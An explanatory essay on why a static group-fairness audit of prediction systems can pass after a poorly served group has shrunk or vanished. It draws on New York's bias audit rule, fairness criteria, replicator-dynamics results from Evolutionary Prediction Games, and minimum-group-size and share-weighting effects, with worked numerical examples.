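# Why a one-time group-fairness audit can pass after a disadvantaged group has shrunk or disappeared

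## What does a one-time group-fairness audit measure?

A group-fairness audit checks whether an automated system treats different groups of people alike. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use statistical predictions to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release before trial or a benefit, and the auditor asks whether the results differ between, for example, women and men. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices that come before any such comparison: what the system is for, which groups matter, and who falls under the system. The last of these is easy to overlook because an auditor works from records of people the system has already handled. If the system serves one group so badly that members stop using it, the records contain fewer of them over time, and an auditor who arrives late may find that everyone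 who remains gets equal treatment.

People now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace the term to housing and employment studies in the United States, in which researchers sent out testers or fictitious résumés to see whether race affected the reply. Vecchione and colleagues warn that an audit gives only a "thin slice" of a process. For example, of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 looked at the job offer itself.

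A static audit assesses how a system treats groups, using data from one point in time. Most statistical work on auditing takes this form. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes existing methods as mostly batch tests on fixed datasets. Mitchell and colleagues list evaluating all decisions at once among the field's standard assumptions, and point out that it ignores how people change their behaviour in response to those decisions.

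### An audit from start to finish

New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools, and the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* include a worked example. Under the rule, the auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The sample in the example is historical data on applicants to several employers, supplied by the vendor of a résumé-screening tool. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected, which was 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979.

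The verdict requires a tolerance, meaning the largest disparity that still counts as a pass, and § 5-301 sets none. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions a familiar one from the legal literature, the "80% rule", under which a group's selection rate should stay above four fifths of the other group's. In the example, women and every racial group pass easily by this rule. Only Native American or Alaska Native women fall short; the tool selected 7 of 17, an impact ratio of 0.789. But these 17 women make up less than 1% of the applicants, and the audit rule lets an auditor leave any category below 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, so a group can drop out of the comparison while its members are still applying. The summary must then give a justification for the exclusion, along with the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

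*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which takes the New York law as its illustration, treats such audits as hypothesis tests. A general formula for the quantity under test comes from Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. For a group G they define the disparity as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ

Here L is the score the auditor gives each person (for example, 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one), E[L | G] is the average score within the group, and θ is a target such as the average over everybody. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) instead uses the absolute difference between two groups' rates. Under either definition, the system passes if the disparity is within the tolerance.

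### The rates that auditors compare

Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the system's prediction or decision, and A for a person's group, with 1 as the favourable value of Y and Ŷ. Accuracy disparity is the difference between the share of correct predictions in one group and in another:

Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = 1)

Overall accuracy equality holds when this difference is zero, so that every group in the data receives equally accurate predictions. Demographic parity concerns the decisions alone, right or wrong, and holds when groups receive favourable ones at equal rates:

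Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, narrows the comparison to qualified people, those with Y = 1. It holds when the system accepts them at equal rates in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses invented counts of people on parole that can illustrate all of these definitions. A "success" is someone who completes parole without a new arrest, and a prediction of success is the favourable decision. The last column shows the same men after an adjustment to the predictions.

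| | Women | Men | Men, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on parole | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct predictions | 600 (60%) | 900 (60%) | 1,100 (73%) |
| Predicted to succeed | 500 (50%) | 700 (47%) | 500 (33%) |
| Predicted to succeed, among those who did | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

Before the adjustment, 60% of predictions are correct for both sexes, so the accuracy disparity is zero. Overall accuracy equality and equal opportunity both hold. Demographic parity fails by 3 percentage points, but an audit with a 5-point tolerance would pass it. After the adjustment, the accuracy disparity is 13 points and the gap in favourable predictions is 17, so both fail at the same tolerance.

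The reason for the adjustment is that it removes a difference that none of the three criteria measures. Before the adjustment, 400 of the 700 men predicted to succeed went on to fail (57%), compared with 200 of the 500 women (40%). Berk and colleagues conclude that, except in trivial cases, no system can satisfy every kind of equality at once, and that the main complication is differences in the groups' underlying success rates. An auditor therefore has to choose which kinds of equality to test for.

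Auditors do not often choose overall accuracy equality, because it counts wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals together. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, recommends it only where both mistakes are equally harmful. The criterion matters here because people may well stay with a system that classifies them correctly and leave one that doesn't. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) proves that if they do, the criterion holds in expectation once group sizes reach equilibrium.

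All of these criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of Y, Ŷ and A. With two groups, two outcomes and two possible predictions, that distribution is a table of eight cells. The table leaves out the features the system uses and the history of the data. A population that has lost half of one group can therefore have the same proportions in the eight cells as a population that never had those people, and an oblivious criterion then gives the same result for both.

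### Finding violations and certifying their absence

Proving that a disparity exceeds the tolerance is different from proving that it does not, and the same data can fail to prove either. Suppose a sample shows an accuracy gap of 2 points, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, and the tolerance is 5 points. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from −2 to 6 points. An auditor looking for violations has found none, because a gap within the tolerance fits the data, but an auditor who must certify that there is no violation has to refuse, because a gap of 6 points fits too. If the margin of error were 1 point, the second auditor could issue the certificate.

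Cherian and Candès built one method for flagging violations and another for certifying fairness. They tested flagging on 58 combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 defendants rated by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They flagged groups whose false positive rate exceeded the average by more than 5 percentage points, and limited the expected proportion of false flags to 10%. They set a stricter standard for certification, requiring bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously, because they consider a false certificate of fairness more serious than a false alarm.

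Other procedures are more lenient. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test fails to reject the hypothesis of exact equality. The test may fail to reject only because there were too few people to test, a situation that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the "no-power zone". Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, start from the hypothesis that the disparity lies within the tolerance and certify a violation only when they have proof of one, so a system passes if there is too little evidence against it. Their theorems also require every audited group's share of the population to stay above a fixed floor, and a group that is disappearing from the data will eventually fall below it.

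Even the strictest certificate depends on the population sampled. Cherian and Candès assume that the audit data are independent draws from a single distribution. They extend their method to certain shifts from that distribution, but the evidence still comes only from the people in the sample.

### Four populations

People are left out at several points between the population a system could affect and the rows in an auditor's file. The eligible population is everyone who could use the system or be judged by it. The entered population is everyone who has ever used it or been judged by it. An entry cohort is everyone who entered at a given time, followed even if they later left. The present population is everyone still using the system or being judged by it at the time of the audit. The sampled population is everyone whose records the auditor has.

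The process that determines who enters the audited population can itself be unfair. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of lenders who discriminate when screening people before they apply. A model may then satisfy a fairness criterion among applicants even though the way people became applicants was unfair. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) consider an employer whose past discrimination has changed who applies. A firm that "women candidates know not to apply to" can look impartial when an auditor compares its hires with its applicants. Fawkes and colleagues therefore want auditors to name and defend a "reference population", in which the rates ought to be equal, and they add that no general rule can pick it. They found some form of selection bias in 85% of the 14 standard fairness datasets they examined.

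Sampling from the present population also leaves people out. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it made the loan, so accuracy and equal opportunity are unknown among the people it refused. An auditor without access to the system's records may have to test the system on other people. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025) simulated a platform with an income model trained on Californians and found that the auditor's estimate was considerably biased whichever state the auditor used as the reference.

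A hypothetical example shows how much the populations can differ. Two groups of equal size can borrow from the same lender, and the auditor samples one in ten of the people who still apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Entered | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Present | 4,500 | 300 |
| Sampled | 450 | 30 |
| Approved, in the sample | 225 (50%) | 15 (50%) |

Demographic parity holds exactly. If the sample is representative, the lender approves 2,250 members of Group A and 150 of Group B, which is 22.5% and 1.5% of those eligible. This gap does not prove wrongdoing, since members of Group B may want fewer loans or have found a better lender. But the audit would give the same result if the lender had driven them away.

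The formulas above conceal this because they leave out a condition. In full, the approval rate in an audit is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, S = 1)

where S = 1 marks the people in the sample, and the same condition belongs in the formulas for accuracy and equal opportunity. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use this notation to separate a selected population from the full one. They warn that comparisons between groups may be invalid under selection bias unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

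When a group has no members in the sample, its rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the group contributes nothing to any gap. Criteria based on the worst-off group rather than on equality have the same weakness. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, computes worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy among groups with at least 25 people in the test data, so the score goes up if the worst-served group is removed.

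A pass therefore means that the system treats the groups in this sample alike, by the chosen criterion and within the tolerance. It provides no information about groups missing from the sample. A system that has served everyone well from the start can pass, and so can one that served a group so badly that its members went elsewhere.

### Absent groups and unlabelled people

A group's share is its fraction of the present population. Suppression is a fall in that share, possibly to zero, caused by how the system treats the group, whether or not anyone intends it. In the lending case, Group B supplied 3,000 of the 8,000 entrants (38%) and now makes up 300 of the 4,800 people present (6%). This fall is suppression if Group B's members left because the lender wrongly refused them or charged them more, but not if they left because a cheaper lender opened in their neighbourhood. A static audit's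 data include neither the fall nor its cause.

A suppressed group differs from one whose members are in the data but lack labels. In the New York example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, whom the auditor left out of the calculations. The file still contains an application and a decision for each of them, and the Rules of the City of New York require the auditor to state how many there are. An auditor can also ask them for the missing information or infer it from proxies, though inference introduces some error.

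Tomar used American census survey data to test whether an audit would recommend a different method for correcting unfairness when race and sex labels were hidden from those methods. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 54%. This is reassuring about the stability of the recommendation when labels are missing, but it doesn't address people missing from the data, because Tomar kept everyone's record and used the true labels in the evaluation. If the last 300 members of Group B stopped applying, every remaining applicant could have a correct label, and nothing in the new sample would show that Group B had ever applied.

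## How can a population pass because a group has gone?

The lender in the earlier example lost nine tenths of Group B's entrants, and the audit still found equal approval rates. Those counts were chosen to illustrate the point, but in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, 2025), Eden Saig and Nir Rosenfeld prove that a feedback loop between a model and its users can produce a similar result by itself. They use tools from evolutionary biology, with groups of users in place of species and accurate predictions in place of food. Accuracy is scarce because one model serves everybody and usually can't suit every group equally well.

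### The game

Users fall into K groups, and group k has a share p_k of the present population. Each group has its own fixed distribution of features and correct labels. The system's operator trains a model h on data from the whole present population, so a large group influences the model more than a small one. Write acc_k(h) for the probability that h is right about a random member of group k. Saig and Rosenfeld define the group's fitness as its expected accuracy:

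F_k(p) = E[acc_k(h)]

Here p is the list of all the groups' shares, and the expectation averages over the randomness in drawing a training sample and fitting a model to it. Every group's share influences the model and therefore each group's fitness, which makes the situation a game.

The shares then change according to fitness. Saig and Rosenfeld have in mind users who invite friends to a service that works for them, and who leave or warn others off when it doesn't. Their theorems require little more than a positive correlation between growth and fitness. The best-known rule of this kind is the replicator equation:

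dp_k/dt = p_k × (F_k − F̄)

F̄ is the average fitness of everyone present, which here is the system's overall accuracy. A group's share grows when its accuracy is above this average and shrinks when it is below, and the change is faster the further the group is from the average. A group with no members stays at zero because of the factor p_k.

A population that follows this rule, known as replicator dynamics, comes to rest at certain states, and the most important of them are Nash equilibria. In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. That may sound like something only careful reasoners would find, but, as *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains, adaptive processes can also lead there under some conditions. In the population version, every group that still has members has the highest fitness of any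 group:

support(p*) ⊆ argmax_k F_k(p*)

The support is the set of groups with a share above zero. When the condition holds, all the groups present have the same fitness, so none has above-average fitness and the shares stop changing. Every game of this type has at least one such state.

### Why the survivors have equal accuracy

The paper gives a short proof that overall accuracy equality holds in expectation at a Nash equilibrium (Proposition 3.2 in the first version, Proposition 1 in the revision).

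1. Let p* be a Nash equilibrium, and let a be the highest fitness of any group at p*.
2. Take any surviving group k, so that its share is above zero. By the definition of Nash equilibrium, k is among the groups with the highest fitness, so F_k(p*) = a.
3. Fitness is expected accuracy, so E[acc_k(h)] = a.
4. The same holds for every other surviving group, so any two of them have the same expected accuracy.

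The second step applies only to groups with members. If a group is extinct, meaning its share has gone to zero, we can conclude only that its fitness is at most a, because a is the maximum. The model might be as accurate for the group's former members as for the surviving groups, or it might be wrong about every one of them. The surviving groups would have equal accuracy either way.

Replicator dynamics can also stop at states that are not Nash equilibria. If everyone present belongs to Group B, Group A stays at zero even if the model would be more accurate for A than for B. Such a state is unstable, because a few arrivals from A would start to displace B. Until they arrive, though, the model is equally accurate for all groups present.

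The proposition establishes equal accuracy across surviving groups only in expectation, meaning on average over repeated sampling and training, so a particular model may still be somewhat more accurate for one surviving group than for another. It also covers only accuracy, so demographic parity and equal opportunity may both fail when two or more groups survive. If a single group survives, all three criteria hold trivially.

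### A model that never changes

If the operator trains the model once and never retrains it, each group's accuracy stays constant. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that in this case only the group with the highest initial accuracy survives (or several groups, if they tie), that this state is stable, and that overall accuracy never falls along the way. Biologists call the first result competitive exclusion, in which a species with even a slight advantage displaces all others competing for the same resource.

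A worked example shows the process. A model is right about 90% of Group A and 80% of Group B, and the groups start with 70% and 30% of the population. In each round, multiply each group's share by its accuracy and divide by the overall accuracy. This is what happens if a group's retention rate equals its accuracy and newcomers arrive in the same proportions as the people who stayed. In the first round, B's share becomes

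0.30 × 0.80 / 0.87 = 0.276

and the later rounds repeat the calculation with the new shares.

| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 11.7% | 88.8% |
| 20 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 89.6% |
| 26 | 98.03% | 1.97% | 89.8% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.0% |

The ratio of B's share to A's falls to 8/9 of its previous value each round, so after t rounds it is (3/7) × (8/9)^t. B's share drops below 2% in round 26. The New York rules let an auditor leave a category below that level out of the impact ratios.

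Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 89.8% because people in the group with lower accuracy are leaving. The model is the same and nobody receives better predictions, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy could mistake the effect of driving people away for an improvement in the system. Under this rule, the increase in each round equals the variance in accuracy between the groups, weighted by their shares, divided by the current overall accuracy. In the first round the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.0021, and dividing by 0.87 gives an increase of 0.24 percentage points. A larger gap between the groups would make overall accuracy rise faster, and with no gap it would not rise at all.

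How long this takes depends on the growth rule. In their simulations, Saig and Rosenfeld add 1 to each group's fitness before comparing it with the average, which weakens the effect of differences in accuracy. Under this rule, with the same accuracies and starting shares, B would fall below 2% in round 57. A round also has no fixed length in the theory and could be a day or a year.

### Retraining on whoever is left

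Most operators soon retrain their models. A new model could correct the old one's mistakes, but the operator fits it to the current population, in which Group B already has a smaller share, so errors on B count for less in training.

Saig and Rosenfeld first analyse an ideal case, in which the operator has unlimited data and computing power and always deploys the most accurate model of its type for the current population. Overall accuracy again never falls. An equilibrium may contain several groups, but if each group has a different ideal model, every stable equilibrium contains only one.

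For any fixed model, overall accuracy plotted against A's share is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies. At each share, the ideal operator uses the model with the highest line, so its accuracy follows the upper edge of all the lines. This edge can sag in the middle but can never bulge upward. Its slope at any point is A's accuracy minus B's, and since the better-served group grows, the population always moves up the curve. At the bottom of the sag, the slope is zero and both groups have equal accuracy, so they could coexist there. But a small change in the shares puts the population on a slope, and it then moves away from the bottom towards one of the ends.

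Suppose a model has one setting, between 0 and 1, and the best value is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Each group's accuracy is 90%, minus 20 percentage points times the square of the distance between the setting and the group's best value. The most accurate setting for the whole population then equals B's share of it. With equal shares, the operator chooses 0.5, and both groups get 85%. If A's share grows to 60%, the operator chooses 0.4, which gives A 86.8% and B 82.8%, so A's share grows further.

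This example starts with A at 70% and B at 30%, where the model is 88.2% accurate for A and 80.2% accurate for B. The shares update as in the earlier example. If the operator keeps the first model, B falls below 2% in round 33. If the operator retrains every round, this happens in round 18, by which time accuracy for B has dropped to about 71%. Retraining nearly halves the time because the model becomes less accurate for B as B's share falls. If B had started with 70%, the same process would have removed A, even though the two groups are equally easy to predict when each has its own model.

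An exception occurs when groups have the same ideal model and that model is equally accurate for each of them. Competition then favors none of these groups over the others, so they can survive together while a third group disappears.

### What can keep groups together

With ideal models, coexistence between groups is unstable because the operator aims for high overall accuracy and users tend to go where accuracy is higher, which both push the population in the same direction. Real training methods are imperfect, and some of their flaws help the smaller group. Saig and Rosenfeld built several small examples to show how.

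One defect comes from proxy losses, which programmers minimise because directly minimising the number of errors is computationally hard. A common one is the hinge loss, which penalises a misclassified point more heavily the further it lies on the wrong side of the model's boundary. This tends to bias the model against whichever class is rarer in the data. In the constructed example, the groups are mirror images, with negative cases more common in Group A and positive cases more common in Group B. Training on either group alone shifts the boundary and causes errors, but with equal shares the two biases cancel and the model classifies everyone correctly. If B then grows slightly, the boundary moves into a region that contains more of B's members than of A's. B loses more accuracy than A, and the shares become equal again.

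This stability can depend on the strength of regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely the model fits its data. When Saig and Rosenfeld set the strength to 10, coexistence was unstable and a single group took over. At 100, coexistence was the only stable state. At 1,000, there were five equilibria, and the outcome depended on the groups' starting shares. The population returned to equality if it started between roughly 20:80 and 80:20, and lost a group if it started outside that range. The groups' data were the same in all three cases, so a technical setting that an operator might choose for other reasons determined whether a group disappeared.

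Overfitting to noisy labels can also make coexistence stable. The nearest-neighbour method gives each new person the label of the most similar person in the training data, so it reproduces mistakes in those labels. Suppose 80% of each group belongs to one class, a fifth of the labels in that class are wrong, and the groups have opposite majority classes. Saig and Rosenfeld's formulas then give a model trained only on A an accuracy of 74.4% for A and 80% for B. Because the model would be more accurate for the absent group, B grows as soon as a few of its members arrive. The groups settle at equal shares, with 73.1% accuracy for both. Each group would get slightly higher accuracy alone, so coexistence can be stable without benefiting either group. When the method takes a vote among three or five neighbours, coexistence can be stable and also more accurate for both groups than being alone.

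In another construction, both groups benefit from coexisting when the sample is small, but nothing in the training process keeps them together. A model trained on n people from one group has an expected error rate of at least 1/(8n), while a model trained on n people from an equal mixture has an expected error rate of at most 2 × (3/4)^n. With 40 people, these bounds are 0.31% and 0.002%.

An operator who knows that a coexistence state is desirable can also deliberately stabilise it. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* describes a method that trains as if the population had moved equally far from the target in the opposite direction. If the target is equal shares and A has grown to 60%, the operator weights the data as if A had only 40%. In the example with one setting, this gives A 82.8% and B 86.8%, and B recovers. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the method stabilises a coexistence equilibrium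 of ideal models that includes every group. The operator needs to know or estimate where that equilibrium is, and needs enough data from B to reweight.

### Experiments with real images and simulated users

Two experiments test whether these effects occur in neural networks. Both use standard image datasets divided into artificial groups, and measure a network's accuracy for each group as the groups' shares vary.

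The first uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Four-fifths of Group A's digits are even, and four-fifths of Group B's are odd. Within each group's more common digits, the researchers changed a fifth of the labels to another digit. This made 16% of all labels wrong, which limits accuracy to 84%. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the groups had a stable coexistence equilibrium with 80.4% accuracy on new images. Accuracy on the training images was 98.7%, which suggests that the network had memorised many of the wrong labels and that the mechanism therefore resembles the one in the nearest-neighbour example.

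In the second, Group A consists of photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images of animals and vehicles, and Group B consists of mirror images of photographs from the same set. Over 20 repetitions, a network trained on equal shares of both was 93.5% accurate for each group. But equal shares were an unstable equilibrium, and the two stable equilibria contained one group each, with an accuracy of 92.6%. The 99% confidence intervals were 0.1 percentage points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Losing one group therefore made predictions worse even for the remaining group, because the network no longer benefited from the other group's data. When the researchers applied their reweighting method in a simulation, the groups stayed at equal shares.

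These results show that ordinary training can produce both outcomes, and that a developer may find it hard to predict which. They provide no evidence about whether people leave, because the researchers didn't observe any users' decisions. They measured accuracy at a set of fixed shares and then calculated how the shares would move if users followed the replicator equation.

### Extinction and coexistence both pass

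Once the population reaches equilibrium, an auditor can't tell the two outcomes apart. The table compares five equilibria from the examples above.

| Example | Groups present | Their accuracy | Accuracy for B if absent | Accuracy gap among those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model (90/80) | A | 90% | 80% | None |
| Retrained model with one setting | A | 90% | 70% | None |
| Retrained model with one setting | A and B | 85% each | – | None |
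| Nearest neighbour | A | 74.4% | 80% | None |
| Nearest neighbour | A and B | 73.1% each | – | None |

A static audit calculates the last column, which is the same in every row, and has no data for the fourth column. Overall accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a group has gone either, because it is higher after extinction than under coexistence in the example with one setting, but lower in the experiment with photographs.

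A population with more groups can pass the audit in more ways. Saig and Rosenfeld simulated three groups under ideal retraining and found seven equilibria: one with all three groups, three with two groups, and three with only one. Overall accuracy equality holds at all seven, but only the single-group equilibria are stable. In the long run, the simulated population therefore passes the audit because two of its three groups have gone.

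Saig and Rosenfeld ask, about fair outcomes observed today, "could this be because some groups were historically driven out of the game?" They do not assume that a group's extinction is always bad. Users of competing video formats may all benefit when one format wins, whereas a platform that recommends music or films may want to keep a varied audience. An audit could find equal accuracy in either case.

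### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof that survivors have equal accuracy assumes that each group grows or shrinks according to accuracy alone, and by the same rule. People also stay or leave because of price, habit or the lack of an alternative. The revised version of *Evolutionary Prediction Games* allows for some of this by giving each group its own retention function, which converts accuracy into fitness. With two groups, ideal retraining still leads to a single survivor as long as both functions are increasing. At an equilibrium where both groups survive, their fitness is equal but their accuracy can differ.

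Suppose that B's members in the 90/80 example have nowhere else to go, and 90% of them stay each round despite an accuracy of 80%. The retention rates are now equal, so the shares stay at 70% and 30%, and the accuracy disparity stays at 10 points. An audit with a 5-point tolerance and a reasonable sample would detect the disparity. A static audit is therefore more likely to detect poor treatment when the people affected cannot leave.

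Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of user satisfaction in some systems. A voice assistant that misunderstands its users is of little use to them. But if a lender wrongly predicts that a borrower will repay, the borrower still gets the loan and may well come back. The theory fits better where users want a correct prediction than where they want a particular decision.

The game also assumes that newcomers don't restore a shrinking group, but people who keep arriving from the eligible population can prevent its extinction. Suppose newcomers make up 5% of users in each round of the 90/80 example, and 30% of them belong to B. B's share then settles at about 10%. This is still suppression, because B has lost two thirds of its original share, but the population never reaches accuracy equality, and a large enough sample would reveal the 10-point gap at any time. A pass is more likely where a group's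 bad experience also discourages others from joining.

Another assumption is that each group's distribution stays fixed, so the members who leave are no different from those who stay. This simplifies the mathematics but is often implausible, because people the system misjudges have more reason to leave than people it judges correctly. If they leave first, the group's measured accuracy can rise, and an audit could find equality while many of the group's members are still present.

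Under the game's own assumptions, equality takes much longer. A shrinking group disappears only in the limit, because multiplying a positive share by a positive number never gives zero. In a real population, the last member does eventually leave. In the 90/80 example, B is down to about one person in 10,000 after 71 rounds. The model is still 10 points less accurate for that person than for members of A, and exact equality comes only after that person leaves.

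## What does the audit show while a group is still shrinking?

While a group is shrinking, the system still makes more mistakes about its remaining members than about other people, so an auditor who comes before they have all left should find the gap. In the 90/80 example, the accuracy disparity is 10 points in every round, twice a tolerance of 5 points. In the example with retraining, it grows from 8 points at the start to 19 points in round 18. If most systems behave like this, it seems suppression should rarely cause a pass, because bad treatment should get easier to detect until the last members leave.

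The gap persists, and retraining often widens it. But the evidence for the gap can weaken at the same time, because it comes from fewer and fewer people.

### How poor service and falling numbers reinforce each other

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) described this feedback seven years before *Evolutionary Prediction Games*. One of its examples is a speech recogniser that works well on average but badly for people with a minority accent, which the paper calls representation disparity. If those people leave, retraining makes the recogniser even worse for them, which the paper calls disparity amplification.

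In their model, the expected number of users from group k changes each round as follows:

N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) × ν(R_k) + b_k

R_k is the group's average loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are for its members. The retention function ν gives the fraction of members who stay at that loss, and this fraction falls as the loss rises. The last term, b_k, is the number of newcomers from the group, which is the same every round. The operator retrains the model each round on whoever is present.

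Newcomers keep a group's expected size from falling below b_k, so with a fixed model, a badly served group's share levels off, as B's did in the earlier example with newcomers.

Retraining can push the share much lower, even if both groups start out equal in size and equally well served. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that such a fair state is unstable, for K groups and a strongly convex loss, whenever

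ρ(∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ) > K × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

On the left, ∇L contains the slope of each group's loss as the model's parameters change, H is the curvature of the average loss, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Together they measure how far the groups' losses move when the mix of users changes slightly. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users who leave each round. Newcomers replace them in equal numbers, which pulls the groups back towards equality. The slope −ν′(R) measures how strongly users react to a change in loss. The fair state is fragile if the groups need different models, few newcomers arrive, or users react strongly to changes in loss.

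In their simplest example, every member of one group has the value −1 and every member of the other has the value 1. The model gives everyone the same estimate, θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their value. The best θ is the average of all users' values, so with groups of equal size it is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the retention rate is e^(−loss), about 37% of users stay each round. The left side of the condition is then 4 and the right side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the fair state is unstable.

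A small disturbance leads to the same answer. Suppose the second group is 1% above its equilibrium size and the first is 1% below. The estimate θ moves to 0.01, which lowers the second group's loss by about 0.02 and raises its retention by about 2%. Since the group also started with 1% more members, about 3% more people stay than at equilibrium. Stayers make up only 37% of the group and newcomers the rest, so the group is now 1.1% above its equilibrium size. The imbalance grows by a tenth each round, and θ eventually approaches 1. By then the second group has almost no loss, while the first has a loss of nearly 4 and keeps only about 2% of its members each round.

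If the model uses the median instead of the average, θ jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group outnumbers the other, and no retention function can prevent this.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that separated two classes with a straight line, for users drawn from two Gaussian clusters. One line was accurate for both clusters, but the best line for either cluster alone was right only half the time for the other. Each cluster gained 1,000 new users per round, and the share of users who stayed equalled the classifier's accuracy for their cluster. At first, the classifier was about equally accurate for both. Chance differences then left one cluster slightly smaller, and retraining moved the line to favour the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller cluster fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A different training method prevented this fall.

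An audit in the early rounds would have correctly passed this system, because it treated both groups well at the time. After the collapse, the accuracy gap is large but the group is small. If each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with 50% accuracy loses half its members each round and settles at 2,000, while a group with 99% accuracy settles at 100,000. The smaller group then makes up about 2% of users. An audit can still pass the system if it leaves out small groups, weights each gap by the group's share of users, or has too few records to detect the gap.

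### Minimum group sizes

Auditors often exclude groups below a certain size, for good reason. In a group of five people, a single mistake changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) required at least 100 test records per group in its audits of models for income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. To compare error rates, it also required 30 people with a positive outcome and 30 with a negative one. Only 11.6% of the records in the readmission data are positive, so a group with an average readmission rate needs about 260 records to be included in that comparison. Tomar's worst-group score requires 25 records per group, and New York City's rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

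In a random sample of 1,000 records drawn from the 90/80 example in each round, B has 300 records at the start. It falls below 100 in round 12, below 25 in round 24 and below 2% of the sample in round 26. The model is as inaccurate for B as before, but an auditor who uses one of these cut-offs as a minimum group size leaves B out once it falls below that size.

The verdict can change abruptly when a group stops qualifying. Zhang and Chu define a gap as the highest rate minus the lowest among the groups that qualify. Suppose the data also include a third group, for which the model is 88% accurate. The accuracy gap is 10 points while B qualifies and 2 points once it doesn't. With a tolerance of 5 points, the system fails in one round and passes in the next.

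A careful auditor would keep B in the table, with its number of records, estimated accuracy and margin of error, and would state that there is too little data for a verdict. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below the minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that the flag is not evidence of equal treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian method when any of the relevant counts is below 30. This method starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and gives a valid, though wide, range at any sample size.

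Another common remedy is to pool small groups, but this can hide the gap again. If an auditor combines 20 records from B with 80 from a group for which the model is 90% accurate, the pooled accuracy is 88%.

### Weighting the gap by the group's share

Some fairness metrics reduce a small group's influence gradually instead of cutting it off. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to test a very large number of subgroups at once. They imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population divided evenly by race and sex. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on either characteristic alone, yet it refuses every Black woman. Checking all such combinations means checking many tiny groups, whose rates are hard to estimate. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each group's deviation from the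 overall rate by the group's share:

violation = share of the group × |rate in the group − overall rate|

The system passes if this product is below a limit for every group. They acknowledge that the definition lets an auditor ignore very small groups, but consider this necessary for statistical reasons. They apply the definition to acceptance rates and to false positive rates. For false positive rates, the weight is the share of people who both belong to the group and have a negative outcome.

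In the 90/80 example, applying the same formula to accuracy gives an initial violation of 0.30 × (0.87 − 0.80) = 0.021. By round 26, overall accuracy has risen to 89.8%, so B is further below it than before, but B's share has fallen to 2%, so the violation is only 0.02 × 0.098 = 0.002. With a limit of 0.01, the system fails the audit through round 10 and passes after that. In round 26, it would pass even if the model were right about only 40% of B.

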